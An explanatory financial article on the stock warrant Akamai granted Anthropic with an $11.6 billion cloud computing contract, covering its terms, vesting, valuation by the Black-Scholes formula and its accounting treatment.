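# Akamai's share warrant to Anthropic: terms, value and consequences

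## The cloud contract and the warrant that came with it

Akamai Technologies is an American company that delivers websites and video over the internet, protects them from attack and rents out computing capacity. On September 24, 2026, it announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had committed to buy $11.6 billion of that capacity over seven years. As part of the deal, Akamai issued Anthropic a warrant, which is a right to buy a company's stock at a fixed price until a set date. If Anthropic earns and uses the whole warrant, it will receive preferred shares equivalent to 7,741,020 common shares, about 5% of Akamai. A warrant that a supplier gives a customer in connection with the customer's purchases, as here, is called a customer warrant.

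### The two companies

Akamai began with content delivery. It keeps copies of its customers' pages and videos on servers in many places, so that viewers can load them from a server nearby. For the second quarter of 2026, Akamai (2026) reported $396 million of revenue from delivery and related applications, 6% less than a year earlier. Revenue from security, which now brings in more than half of the company's total, grew 10% to $604 million.

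Anthropic is buying from Akamai's smallest business, Cloud Infrastructure Services, which rents computing power to customers who run their own software on it. The business took in $99 million in the quarter, about 9% of Akamai's $1.1 billion. It is the fastest-growing of Akamai's businesses, at 39% a year, and Akamai began reporting it separately only in 2026. The growth has not yet helped profits. Akamai's operating margin under standard US accounting rules fell from 15% to 7% over the year to June. IT-Times' *Akamai im 3. Quartal* (2026) similarly describes strong demand for cloud services, single-digit revenue growth and declining profitability in the third quarter.

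Anthropic needs computing capacity to train its models and run them for customers, and it has been buying from many suppliers. Riley (2026), in *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal*, lists a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of data center capacity in Kentucky, from which the owner, TeraWulf, expects about $19 billion. Anthropic also has an agreement with the chipmaker Micron to supply memory and storage. In August, Reuters reported a $45 billion agreement to rent AI computing power from the data center company Nscale (KSL, *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*). The Akamai contract is mid-sized for Anthropic compared with these deals, but very large for Akamai. Spread evenly over seven years, $11.6 billion comes to about $1.66 billion a year, roughly four times what Akamai's whole cloud business was earning at its second-quarter pace.

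### From the May order to the September warrant

When it reported first-quarter results on May 7, Akamai (2026) disclosed that a "leading frontier model provider", meaning a developer of the most capable AI models, had committed $1.8 billion over seven years for cloud services. Akamai did not name the customer. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Inks $1.8 Billion Computing Deal With Akamai* (2026) identified the customer as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment, and Akamai would not add to its earlier disclosure.

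Akamai and Anthropic reached a master services agreement on May 5, two days before the results came out, which fits Bloomberg's account. The agreement sets the general terms for Anthropic's orders of capacity from Akamai, so that each order need not repeat them. According to The Next Web's *Akamai’s stock had its best day in 22 years*, the $1.8 billion order was the largest contract in Akamai's history, and the stock rose 27% in a day.

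On September 18, Akamai and Anthropic agreed to two project plans, which are orders for specified capacity under their master services agreement. Each plan runs for seven years, and together they are worth $11.6 billion. Akamai issued the warrant the same day. The announcement followed on September 24, and Akamai's shares jumped more than 20% in after-hours trading. KSL's report, which comes from Reuters, dates the signing to September 24, but the warrant agreement is dated September 18. The earlier date affects the warrant's value because the agreement fixed the price Anthropic would pay for the shares before the stock market knew about the contract.

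Akamai said this was its first cloud deal with a customer to include a warrant. Tom Leighton, its co-founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg that the warrant was "a serious step" but made sense here because "it helps bring the companies together", according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Can Build 5% Akamai Stake Through Cloud Spending* (2026). If this was the first such deal, the same customer received no right to Akamai stock with its $1.8 billion order for capacity in May, four months earlier.

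The large sums reported in the coverage are easy to confuse. *Anthropic teams up with Akamai in $11.6bn cloud partnership* (Kelly, 2026) puts Anthropic's earlier deal at more than $2.8 billion. But Akamai's second-quarter results give that figure as the total for all the multi-year cloud contracts it had signed with numerous customers in 2026 up to early August. One of those customers, an unnamed US technology company, accounted for more than $600 million.

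| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Anthropic's order of May 2026 | Committed |
| More than $2.8 billion | Akamai's cloud contracts with all customers, January to early August 2026, including the May order | Committed |
| $11.6 billion | Anthropic's two project plans of September 2026 | Committed, with rights to terminate |
| Up to $9 billion | Further purchases by Anthropic over the seven years | Possible only |

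Even the $11.6 billion that Anthropic has agreed to pay depends on Akamai building the capacity and keeping it running. Novaknown, drawing on Akamai's Form 8-K (the report that a listed US company files after an important event), notes that the project plans set requirements for delivery and service availability. Anthropic may terminate a plan after a material outage, under specified conditions, and the master services agreement also allows termination for serious breaches that go unrepaired. To provide the capacity, Akamai expects to need about $5.5 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers).

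Anthropic has not committed to the other $9 billion. It would come in purchases of $3 billion each, "subject to mutually agreed terms", according to Telecompaper's *Akamai signs USD 11.6 bln cloud contract with Anthropic*, so both companies would have to agree to each purchase. The "approximately $20 billion" in most reports is therefore the maximum for the September order and its possible expansion, and it excludes the $1.8 billion from May.

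### Why an AI company buys ordinary processors

The contract is for capacity to meet what Akamai calls Anthropic's "accelerating CPU workload demands". A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor found in every laptop and server. AI companies are better known for competing for graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar AI chips, which do a huge number of simple multiplications at the same time. Running a large AI model consists mostly of such multiplications. Akamai rents out these chips too. In March Akamai (2026) gave details of a four-year, $200 million contract under which another US technology company would use a cluster of several thousand Nvidia GPUs.

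But much of the work around a model is ordinary computing. Suppose a user asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, to fix a bug in a program. The model runs on AI chips and writes a command, which another machine has to execute by opening the files, compiling the program, running its tests and returning the result. The model uses the result to write the next command, and the cycle may repeat hundreds of times. Compiling code and running tests involve long chains of varied, dependent steps, which suit a CPU much better than a GPU. Each agent also needs its own isolated computing environment so that it cannot damage anything outside it.

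Training creates similar demand. Developers improve agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding successful attempts, and each attempt needs an environment to run in and a program to check the outcome. Filtering training data, storing records and passing users' requests to the right machines add to the demand.

Much of this can happen away from the AI chips, because the model and the environment often exchange only text. That makes it plausible business for a company like Akamai, which in March counted 4,400 edge locations, small sites close to internet users (Akamai, 2026). The size of that network does not show whether Anthropic's capacity will sit in those sites or in a few big data centers.

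Akamai did not disclose the exact workloads, and neither company has announced how Anthropic will divide the capacity among serving customers, training and other uses. Agents are the most likely explanation for a CPU order this large. Jacob Bourne, an outside analyst at the research firm Emarketer, also linked the deal to "increasingly compute-intensive agentic workloads" in comments to Reuters.

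### What a warrant is

The financial terms are easier to follow in a small example. Suppose a flour mill has issued 90 common shares, the ordinary kind with votes, and they trade at $10 each. A bakery signs a long contract to buy flour, and the mill gives it a warrant that lets it buy up to two preferred shares in the mill at $50 each over the next seven years.

Preferred stock is a separate class of shares. Its owners often receive dividends before common shareholders do, or get their money back first if the company closes, and they often have no vote. The mill's preferred shares have no vote, and each can be converted into, or exchanged for, five common shares. An exercise price of $50 per preferred share is therefore $10 per underlying common share. The warrant covers ten common shares on an as-converted basis, meaning as if the exchange had already happened.

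The bakery's warrant vests, or becomes usable, in two parts. The bakery may buy the first preferred share once it has paid its first flour bill, and the second only if it orders another year's flour.

Suppose both parts have vested and the mill's common shares have risen to $15. The bakery exercises the warrant by paying $100 for preferred stock equivalent to ten common shares, worth about $150. If the shares had fallen to $6 instead, the bakery would have had no reason to pay $10 each, and would have let the warrant expire without losing anything.

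The exercise reduces the other owners' percentage of the mill, which is called dilution. Someone with nine of the original 90 shares owned 10% of the mill. After the exercise there are 100 shares, as-converted, so those nine shares make up 9%. The mill collects $100, which belongs to all its owners, but it issues stock worth about $150, and the existing owners bear the difference.

Akamai's warrant works the same way, with larger numbers. It covers Series B preferred stock, a non-voting class in which each share is equivalent to 20 common shares. The exercise price is $111.33 per underlying common share. Akamai had 144 million common shares outstanding at the end of June. Another 7.74 million would bring the total to nearly 152 million, reducing a 1% stake in the company to about 0.95%.

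On signing, Anthropic owned no Akamai stock and could not yet buy any under the warrant, although headlines about a "5% stake" can suggest that Akamai gave it shares or that it invested in Akamai. A grant would have given Anthropic stock for free, which would keep some value even after a fall in price, while a purchase would have meant paying at once and losing money if the price dropped. The first 40% of the warrant vests only when Anthropic makes its first payment under Project Plan 3, one of the September orders, as Novaknown points out. The rest depends on the further $9 billion of purchases. Anthropic would then still have to decide to exercise the warrant and pay the fixed price, which comes to about $862 million for all the shares.

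Anthropic's agreement to spend $11.6 billion on computing is better evidence of its confidence in lasting demand for AI cloud services than the warrant is. Bourne told Reuters that the potential stake "can be seen as a vote of confidence" in that demand. Buying $862 million of Akamai stock would have been such a vote, but accepting a warrant commits Anthropic to nothing and exposes it to no loss if Akamai's shares fall.

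## What Anthropic may buy and when

The warrant gives Anthropic until September 2033 to buy up to 387,051 shares of Akamai's Series B preferred stock. Each is equivalent to 20 common shares, for a total equivalent to 7,741,020 common shares. Anthropic must pay $2,226.60 in cash for each Series B share.

### The price and how the companies set it

The warrant's exercise price is $111.33 per underlying common share, and a Series B share costs 20 times as much. Some descriptions of the deal make it look as if $111.33 is the price of a Series B share. Novaknown, for instance, mentions the preferred and common shares together and then gives a price of $111.33 "each", which could refer to either. If a Series B share did cost $111.33, Anthropic could buy about 5% of Akamai for $43 million. But at $111.33 per common share the whole company was worth about $16 billion, so 5% should cost around $800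 million, which is close to the roughly $862 million needed to exercise the full warrant.

The $111.33 is the volume-weighted average price of Akamai's common stock over the 30 trading days before September 18, the date of the warrant agreement. This average is the total amount paid for the shares traded in that period, divided by the number of shares traded. For example, if 1 million shares trade at $100 and 3 million at $120, the volume-weighted average is $115 rather than the simple average of $110, because three quarters of the shares traded at the higher price.

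Thirty trading days are about six weeks, so the period began in early August. Averaging over six weeks keeps one unusual day or very large trade from setting a price that will hold for seven years. At that price, Anthropic gains only if Akamai's stock trades above its late-summer 2026 level. Some other AI suppliers have given customers warrants priced at a penny a share, which are almost free stock.

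Because Anthropic must pay the exercise price in cash, Akamai would issue more shares than under a net exercise, which many warrants allow. In a net exercise, the holder pays nothing and receives only enough shares to equal the value of its gain. If Akamai's common stock stood at $222.66, twice the exercise price, a net exercise of the full warrant would give Anthropic the equivalent of 3.87 million common shares and Akamai no money. With a cash exercise, Akamai would issue the equivalent of all 7.74 million shares and collect $862 million.

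### Why one preferred share stands for 20 common shares

Akamai's charter may explain the unusual ratio. Akamai is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a company issue only as many shares of each class as its charter authorizes. Akamai's *Form 10-Q* (2025), the quarterly report for June 2025, lists 5,000,000 authorized preferred shares. Akamai had set aside 700,000 of them as Series A and had issued none. Akamai (2026) gives the same figures for June 30, 2026, less than three months before the warrant.

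That left 4.3 million preferred shares for any new series. At one preferred share per common share, the warrant would have required 7.74 million, and Akamai would have had to ask its shareholders to approve a charter change. At 20 common shares per preferred share, it required fewer than 400,000.

This is an inference from the share counts, and it explains only part of the choice. A ratio of two to one would also have fitted, but it would have required 3.87 million preferred shares, most of what remained. Akamai had enough common stock available, since its charter authorizes 700 million common shares and it had issued about 153 million by the end of June.

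### Profit without votes

Holders of Series B stock receive dividends and liquidation proceeds (what remains after a closing company pays its debts) as if each of their shares had already been converted into 20 common shares. If Akamai paid a dividend of $1 per common share, for example, each Series B share would receive $20. Series B stock does not have the priority over common stock that preferred shares often carry.

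The dividend right may never matter much. Akamai's cash flow statement for the first half of 2025 shows $800 million in stock buybacks and no dividends. Anthropic would mostly gain from a rise in the share price. Both rights come with the shares, so Anthropic has neither until it exercises the warrant.

Series B shares carry no vote except where Delaware law requires one, mainly on changes to the company's charter that would harm the class itself. If Akamai proposed to halve the dividends on Series B but not on the common stock, for example, the Series B holders would have to approve the change. They would not vote on electing directors or, ordinarily, on approving a merger.

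Anthropic also cannot get votes by converting its shares. They stay non-voting preferred stock as long as Anthropic or one of its wholly owned subsidiaries holds them, and they convert automatically to common stock when the holder transfers them to anyone else.

If Anthropic exercises the warrant and sells 1,000 Series B shares to a pension fund, the fund ends up with 20,000 ordinary Akamai shares, which carry votes. The fund therefore has no reason to demand the discount that buyers often want on stock that can never vote. Anthropic can collect the full market price even though the shares carry no votes until someone else owns them.

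Akamai's other shareholders would therefore be diluted in two steps. Someone who owns 1% of the common stock today would be entitled to about 0.95% of Akamai's dividends after Anthropic exercised the warrant in full, but would still cast 1% of the votes. Their share of the votes would fall to about 0.95% only after Anthropic had sold all the shares it bought.

### The four tranches

The warrant vests in four parts, or tranches. The table gives the number of common shares in each tranche and the cost of exercising it. The last column shows the stake Anthropic would hold after exercising that tranche and all earlier ones, based on Akamai's share count at the end of June.

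| Tranche | Condition for vesting | Common-share equivalent | Cost to exercise | Total stake so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (40%) | Anthropic's first payment under Project Plan 3 | 3,096,408 | About $345 million | 2.1% |
| Second (20%) | A further $3 billion committed | 1,548,204 | About $172 million | 3.1% |
| Third (20%) | Another $3 billion committed | 1,548,204 | About $172 million | 4.1% |
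| Fourth (20%) | Another $3 billion committed | 1,548,204 | About $172 million | 5.1% |

(The tranches do not divide into whole Series B shares: 40% of 387,051 is 154,820.4. The real numbers may differ from these by a fraction of a preferred share.)

The first 40% of the warrant vests all at once, on the first payment under one of the two September orders. A payment under the other order would not trigger it. Anthropic could therefore have the right to buy 3.1 million shares after paying only a small part of what it owes over seven years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Akamai's 11.6 billion dollar Anthropic deal ties cloud revenue*, writes that this part should vest "in connection with" the $11.6 billion commitment, which could wrongly suggest that Anthropic earns it gradually as it spends the money.

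The three later tranches vest based on contractual value, meaning what Anthropic has promised to buy. Anthropic does not have to pay for the capacity or use it first, although Novaknown's headline describes Anthropic as building its stake "through cloud spending". If Anthropic signed an order for another $3 billion in 2029, the second tranche would vest on the commitment, even if the servers came a year later and the payments ran into the 2030s.

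Anthropic cannot trigger these tranches alone, because Akamai has to agree to the terms of each expansion. Each one lets Anthropic buy about 516,000 common shares per $1 billion committed, almost twice the figure of about 267,000 for the first tranche, which covers the original contract. All four tranches have the same exercise price, so an order signed in 2031 would still let Anthropic buy shares at the average price of August and September 2026.

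### How long Anthropic has to use it

The first tranche will probably not vest for some time. According to Nordqvist, Akamai told investors that it expects to begin service in late 2027, build it up through 2028 and eventually earn about $1.7 billion a year from the contract. If Anthropic starts paying when service starts, the first tranche will vest about 15 months after signing, and Anthropic will have a little under six years to use it. An earlier payment would bring the vesting date forward, while a construction delay would probably push it back and leave Anthropic less time before the warrant expires.

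Akamai's projection also implies that the warrant will expire before the contract ends. At $1.7 billion a year, Akamai would earn about $8 billion between the start of 2029 and September 2033. Even with a full year's revenue in 2028, the total would be less than $10 billion, well short of $11.6 billion. The seven-year terms of the two orders therefore probably run from the start of service rather than from signing. If so, Anthropic will have to decide whether to exercise the warrant about a year before its purchases under those orders end.

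The three later tranches face the same deadline. An expansion agreed in 2034 would be too late to earn any shares.

### How large the stake would be

The exact figure behind "about 5%" depends on whether the total includes the new shares issued under the warrant. The warrant covers 7,741,020 shares, or 5.39% of the 143,591,450 common shares Akamai had outstanding on June 30, 2026. Exercising it in full would raise the total to 151,332,470, and Anthropic would own 5.12% of the company.

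The second calculation matches the published figure because both are on an as-converted basis. It also gives the share Anthropic would own. The same method gives about 2% for the first tranche and about 1% for each of the others, as the coverage reports. KSL's "up to 5% stake" is therefore rounded and is not a cap.

The result is not exactly 5%, possibly because the companies used a count that included shares Akamai has promised but not yet issued, such as stock awards to employees. The number 7,741,020 is 5% of about 154.8 million, which is about 3.5 million more than the total above.

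The percentage will keep shifting because the warrant covers a fixed number of shares, while Akamai's total share count changes. In the second quarter of 2026, Akamai bought back 3 million shares, almost as many as the first tranche would add, at an average price of $134.54. If buybacks reduced the existing shares to 130 million before Anthropic exercised the full warrant, Anthropic's stake would be 5.6%.

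New shares would have the opposite effect, and Akamai's investors already faced possible dilution from several sources. Besides employee awards, Akamai had about $7.6 billion of convertible notes on its books at the end of June. These are loans that holders can, under certain conditions, exchange for stock or for cash tied to the stock price. Akamai has also issued warrants before, though not to a customer in a cloud deal. In the second quarter of 2025, it raised $331 million by selling warrants alongside an issue of convertible notes.

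### How the contract could end early

The warrant's vesting depends on the contract surviving, and Anthropic can end the contract in several ways. For example, it can terminate an order after a material, or serious, outage. A brief interruption would not be enough.

Another is the right to end the master services agreement over a serious breach. In contracts of this kind, the injured side can normally do so only if it gives notice of the breach and the other side fails to fix it within a set time.

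Anthropic may also end the contract if a direct competitor gains control of Akamai. Without this clause, a rival AI developer that bought Akamai would be running part of Anthropic's computing. It could see how much capacity Anthropic used and would be responsible for keeping that capacity working. The clause also makes Akamai less attractive to such a buyer, because Akamai could lose the $11.6 billion contract.

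These rights matter to Akamai because it has to spend money long before Anthropic pays. Novaknown reports that Akamai has authorized the manufacturer Jabil to buy about $1.7 billion of memory components, which Akamai must pay for when it receives them. If Akamai cannot use them, it may also have to pay to store or dispose of them.

A termination would most directly affect the unvested parts of the warrant. If Anthropic ended Project Plan 3 before making its first payment, it could not meet the condition for the first tranche. If the whole master services agreement ended, the companies would have no framework for the $3 billion expansions, and the later tranches could not vest unless the companies signed a new agreement.

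When a commercial contract ends, the customer can usually still exercise the vested tranches of its warrant, whose conditions it has met, though sometimes for a shorter period. Unvested tranches usually lapse. Neither Novaknown nor Nordqvist reports which rule Akamai and Anthropic chose, or what they agreed would happen in a takeover.

A takeover needs a separate rule, because if a buyer acquired all of Akamai's common stock for cash, no Akamai shares would be left on the market for Anthropic to profit from. Warrant agreements commonly give the holder of a vested part what a shareholder would have received, minus the exercise price. They differ more on unvested parts, which may vest early, carry over to the buyer or lapse. The rule for unvested parts would matter most to Anthropic in the first year or so, because the whole warrant stays unvested until Anthropic makes its first payment under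 Project Plan 3 or commits to an expansion.

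## What the warrant is worth

Akamai's shares were at $101.44 on December 4, 2026, according to 4investors' *Akamai Aktie* (2026). Anthropic would gain nothing by using the warrant at that price, even if all of it had vested, because the exercise price is about $10 higher. But Anthropic has until 2033 to use it, and the standard formula for pricing such rights values it at roughly $355 million, assuming every tranche vests.

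### What it pays at different share prices

A warrant's intrinsic value is what it would yield if its holder used it today. For Anthropic's warrant:

Intrinsic value = number of shares × the larger of zero and (share price − $111.33)

The warrant's value never falls below zero because Anthropic can decline to exercise it. With all four tranches vested, the warrant covers 7,741,020 shares, and each dollar of share price above $111.33 adds about $7.7 million to its value.

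| Akamai share price | Gain per share | Gain on the whole warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $101.44 (December 4) | $0 | $0 |
| $110.40 (close on September 24, before the announcement) | $0 | $0 |
| $128.99 (after-hours trading that evening) | $17.66 | $137 million |
| $150 | $38.67 | $299 million |
| $200 | $88.67 | $686 million |

Above the exercise price, Anthropic's gain grows much faster than the share price in percentage terms. A one-third rise in the share price, from $150 to $200, more than doubles the gain. If only the first tranche had vested, Anthropic would get 40% of the gain, or about $275 million at $200 a share.

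### Why it has value below the exercise price

Suppose Akamai's stock could end up at only two prices in September 2033, $40 or $200, with equal odds. At $200 Anthropic would gain $88.67 per share, and at $40 it would let the warrant expire and lose nothing. Its average gain would be about $44 per share, even though exercising at today's price would yield nothing.

If the two possible prices were instead $10 and $230, their average would still be $120, but Anthropic's average gain would rise to about $59. Anthropic would gain the extra $30 if the stock did well and bear none of the extra loss if it did badly. A warrant is therefore worth more when the stock is more volatile.

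A warrant's time value is the part of its worth that comes from the chance of a higher share price before expiry. When the stock trades below the exercise price, all of the warrant's worth is time value. Time value shrinks as expiry approaches because the stock has less time to rise.

Anthropic also benefits from paying later. At 4% interest, $84.14 set aside today would grow in seven years to $111.33, the price Anthropic would pay in 2033.

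### Pricing it with the Black-Scholes formula

The economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula in 1973. It gives C, the value today of the right to buy one share:

C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. N(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The other inputs, with values for the evening of the announcement, are:

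- S, the share price: $110.40
- K, the exercise price: $111.33
- T, the years until expiry: 7
- r, the yearly interest rate on a safe loan: 4%
- σ, the volatility, which measures how widely the stock's yearly returns vary: 40%

The formula in this form also assumes no dividends, which fits Akamai's habit of returning money through buybacks instead.

The bottom of the fraction, σ × √T, is 0.40 × 2.646 = 1.058. The logarithm of 110.40/111.33 is −0.008, and the other term on top is (0.04 + 0.08) × 7 = 0.84. So d₁ is 0.832/1.058 = 0.786, and d₂ is 0.786 − 1.058 = −0.272. The bell curve turns these into 0.784 and 0.393. The exercise price in today's money is $84.14, as before, which gives:

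C = $110.40 × 0.784 − $84.14 × 0.393 ≈ $53.50

That is roughly $54 per share, or $414 million for all 7,741,020 shares.

The 0.393 is the model's probability that the stock finishes above $111.33, so the warrant expires worthless about six times in ten. When it pays off, the average gain is about $180 per share, because nothing limits how high the stock can go. Multiplying $180 by 0.393 gives about $71 in 2033, which is worth about $54 today.

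These probabilities assume that Akamai's stock grows on average at the safe interest rate, even though the company is risky, so they are not a forecast. The model uses that rate because a dealer could reproduce the warrant's payoff by buying Akamai shares with partly borrowed money, starting with 0.784 of a share for each share under the warrant and adjusting the holding as the price moved. The warrant should cost the same as that strategy, whatever the dealer believes about Akamai's prospects.

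About half of the $54 does not depend on volatility. If Akamai's stock were certain to grow by 4% a year, the right to buy a share would still be worth $110.40 − $84.14, or about $26. Uncertainty about the price adds the other $27 or so.

### How volatile Akamai's stock is

Volatility is the hardest input to choose. A volatility of 40% means that in about two years out of three, the stock ends the year between 33% below and 49% above its starting price.

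The prices of short-term options on Akamai's stock offer some evidence of its volatility. The volatility that makes the formula match an option's market price is called implied volatility. AlphaQuery's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. (AKAM)* gives 31% for the 30 days after May 30, 2025, before Akamai's large AI contracts. AlphaQuery gave 46% for the 180 days after March 6, 2026, and 65% for the 120 days after June 5, a month after Anthropic's first order. New York University's V-Lab uses past share prices instead of option prices, and its *Akamai Technologies Inc APARCH Volatility Analysis* estimated 56% a year for February 23, 2026.

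None of these extends more than six months ahead, while the warrant lasts seven years. Volatility tends to fall back after a turbulent period, so June's 65% is probably too high for the whole term. The 31% from 2025 is probably too low, because Akamai has since taken on a much larger and riskier construction program. A figure between 40% and 50% seems reasonable.

| Volatility | Value per share at $110.40 | Whole warrant at $110.40 | Whole warrant at $101.44 (December 4) |
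|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $45 | $347 million | $289 million |
| 40% | $54 | $414 million | $355 million |
| 50% | $62 | $479 million | $417 million |
| 60% | $69 | $538 million | $474 million |

The interest rate matters less. Using 3% or 5% instead of 4% changes the $414 million by about $18 million.

### The announcement and the share price since

Anthropic got a much lower exercise price than it would have if the companies had used June's share price, because Akamai's stock fell over the summer. Reuters reported the stock at $149.05 on May 8, after the news of Anthropic's first order, and it was still at about that level on June 5. *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Shares Gap Down on Analyst Downgrade* (Kearing, 2026) reports that an Akamai executive sold shares at an average of $105.63 on September 15, three days before the date of the warrant agreement.

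The exercise price also did not reflect the new contract, since investors learned of the $11.6 billion only on September 24. The after-hours price that evening was $128.99, 17% above the close, while KSL reported a rise of 22%. At $128.99 and 40% volatility, the formula values the whole warrant at about $530 million, so the announcement of the deal added about $116 million to the warrant's value.

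Setting the exercise price after the news, at $128.99, would have removed some of that gain. With the stock at the same level, the warrant would have been worth about $487 million, over $40 million less.

The shares had lost part of their gain by the next day. They were up 15% before the market opened on September 25 (Moadel, 2026, *Akamai Surges 15% on $11.6B Anthropic Cloud Deal*), and another executive sold stock that day at an average of $125.62. Both executives sold under prearranged trading plans, so their sales are evidence of the share price but not of their opinion of the deal. Analysts at JPMorgan and TD Cowen each raised their target prices by $9, about half the after-hours rise, and neither recommended buying the stock.

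By November Akamai's shares had lost more than their entire gain. On November 5, the day the company published third-quarter results, they traded at $77.84, down 9.4% from the previous close (Wallace, 2026, *Akamai Technologies (NASDAQ:AKAM) Announces Earnings Results*). That was 30% below the exercise price. Most of the decline since September came before the results, as the shares had already dropped to about $86 by the day before. The results included delays that pushed about $30 million of revenue into 2027. The shares closed at $83.09 on November 6, then opened at $78.73 on November 9 after the investment bank Baird cut its target from $140 to $92.

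By December 4, the stock had recovered to $101.44, 8% below its level just before the announcement. That day HSBC upgraded Akamai to "buy" and raised its target from $91 to $163, 4investors reports. HSBC expects AI's progress in mathematics to threaten existing encryption, which could force companies and governments to spend heavily on security. Its reasoning had little to do with renting out processors. At HSBC's target price, Anthropic's warrant would have an intrinsic value of $400 million once fully vested. The warrant's value depends on how all of Akamai performs, including a security business much larger than the cloud business Anthropic buys from.

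| Date in 2026 | Share price | Intrinsic value | Formula value at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, close | $110.40 | $0 | $414 million |
| September 24, after hours | $128.99 | $137 million | $530 million |
| November 5, midday | $77.84 | $0 | $226 million |
| December 4 | $101.44 | $0 | $355 million |

### What the formula leaves out

All of these figures assume that the whole warrant vests, which is far from certain. If the first tranche has a 90% chance of vesting and each later tranche has a 30% chance, the $414 million falls to about $224 million. These odds are only an illustration, but 60% of the warrant depends on orders that nobody has placed, so some large reduction is necessary.

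Multiplying by the odds of vesting probably understates the value, though. Anthropic is more likely to expand the contract if Akamai delivers good service on time, and a large new order would be good news for Akamai's stock. So the later tranches are more likely to vest when they are worth more.

Having to wait for vesting does little by itself to reduce the warrant's value to Anthropic. When a stock pays no dividend, a warrant holder usually does best to wait until expiry anyway, because exercising early means paying the $111.33 exercise price sooner and losing protection against a fall in the share price.

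Dilution reduces the value by a smaller amount. The formula assumes an option between outsiders on existing shares, but Akamai would have to issue new ones. Suppose the stock stood at $200 and investors had ignored the warrant until Anthropic exercised it. Akamai would be worth $28.7 billion and would receive another $862 million, but that total would be spread over 151.3 million shares, making each worth about $195.50. Anthropic's gain would be $651 million instead of $686 million, so the correction is at most about 5%. In practice, investors know about the warrant and can allow for the new shares beforehand, in which case the $200 already includes much of the effect.

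Limits on transfer could matter more, because the formula assumes that the holder can sell the option at any time for its full value. Anthropic cannot sell this warrant as easily as an exchange-traded option, so if it needed cash it might have to exercise the warrant and sell the shares. With the warrant vested and the shares at $128.99, that would net $17.66 per share, compared with the formula's value of about $68. Anthropic would lose the difference, which is the warrant's time value.

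Black-Scholes also assumes that prices move smoothly, without sudden jumps like those in Akamai's stock in May and September. Such jumps make any single volatility figure doubtful and would make the dealer's strategy of constant small adjustments hard to carry out.

### How large a discount it amounts to

A customer warrant works much like a rebate in stock, so its value can be compared with the purchases that earn it. At $53.50 per share, the first tranche is worth about $166 million, which is 1.4% of the $11.6 billion contract, or about five weeks of Anthropic's average spending under it. This percentage slightly understates the discount, because the $166 million is a value today while the payments stretch into the 2030s. Discounting the payments at 4% as well, and assuming they start in late 2027, raises the figure to about 1.7%.

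Each later tranche is worth about $83 million, or 2.8% of a $3 billion order. At the December 4 share price, the discounts fall to 1.2% for the original contract and 2.4% for each expansion. Even assuming 60% volatility and the September price, the discount on an expansion would be only 3.6%.

The companies seem to have meant the warrant to encourage expansion, since they tied 60% of it to further orders and gave those orders almost twice as many shares per dollar. But a discount of 2% or 3% is a weak reason to spend $3 billion with Akamai. If a rival offered equally good capacity for $2.9 billion, a tranche worth $83 million would not make up the $100 million difference. Reliability, delivery dates and the work of moving software to another supplier could easily matter more than the warrant.

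The incentive also depends on Akamai's share price when Anthropic decides. Suppose it were considering an expansion in September 2029, with four years left on the warrant. At 40% volatility and 4% interest, the tranche would be worth:

| Share price in September 2029 | Value of one later tranche | Share of a $3 billion order |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $16 million | 0.5% |
| $111.33 | $63 million | 2.1% |
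| $200 | $178 million | 5.9% |

At a share price of $200, the tranche would more than offset the rival's $100 million price advantage, but at $60 it would hardly matter. The warrant is therefore least useful for winning new orders when Akamai's stock is doing badly, which may be when Akamai most needs them.

If Anthropic still held the first tranche, it would have another reason to expand, because a new order could raise the value of the shares it already had the right to buy. With the stock somewhat above the exercise price, a $10 rise would add about $25 million to the tranche's value. That is less than 1% of a $3 billion order, so the added incentive is small.

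Akamai could also take back some of the benefit, since it has to agree to the terms of every expansion. If it expected the tranche to be worth $83 million to Anthropic, it could insist on a higher price for the capacity. The warrant could plausibly lead Anthropic to choose Akamai over a supplier with a similar offer, especially after a strong rise in Akamai's stock, but Anthropic would need other reasons to want the capacity.

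## How the warrant enters the accounts

Anthropic has agreed to pay Akamai $11.6 billion, but Akamai will probably report slightly less revenue than that. Under US accounting standards, a supplier that gives a customer stock usually must deduct the stock's value from the revenue it records from that customer. If the first tranche is valued at $166 million, its formula value, the deduction would average about $24 million a year.

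### Why stock given to a customer reduces revenue

The rule is in ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from contracts with customers. A shop that sells a laptop for $1,000 and gives the buyer $50 in cash has in effect sold it for $950. The same reasoning applies under ASC 606 when the seller hands over its own stock or a right to buy it.

Anthropic is getting both computing capacity and a warrant for its $11.6 billion. If the warrant's first tranche is worth $166 million, that leaves about $11.43 billion for the computing. The $166 million goes into shareholders' equity, because a company's sales of its own stock never count as revenue. For the same reason, the $345 million Anthropic would pay to exercise the first tranche would not be revenue.

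An exception applies when the customer supplies a distinct good or service in return for the stock. Suppose Anthropic had also agreed to test Akamai's security products, and that work was worth $20 million. Akamai would record $20 million of the warrant's value as the cost of the testing and deduct only the other $146 million from revenue. The reported terms include no such service. The closer relationship that Leighton hopes the warrant will bring would not qualify, because Akamai could not buy it separately from anyone.

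### Putting a value on the warrant

ASC 606 originally did not specify when a supplier should value stock promised to a customer. Some companies used the value at signing, while others kept updating it until the customer had earned the stock. The choice would matter for Akamai. At 40% volatility, the formula puts the first tranche at $166 million on September 24, $90 million on November 5 and $142 million on December 4. If Akamai kept updating the value, its revenue from the same hour of computing would depend on its share price.

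The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, settled the question in November 2019 with an update, ASU 2019-08. Suppliers now value these awards as they value employee stock options under Topic 718 of the code, using the fair value on the grant date, when both sides understand the main terms. For this warrant, that date is presumably September 18.

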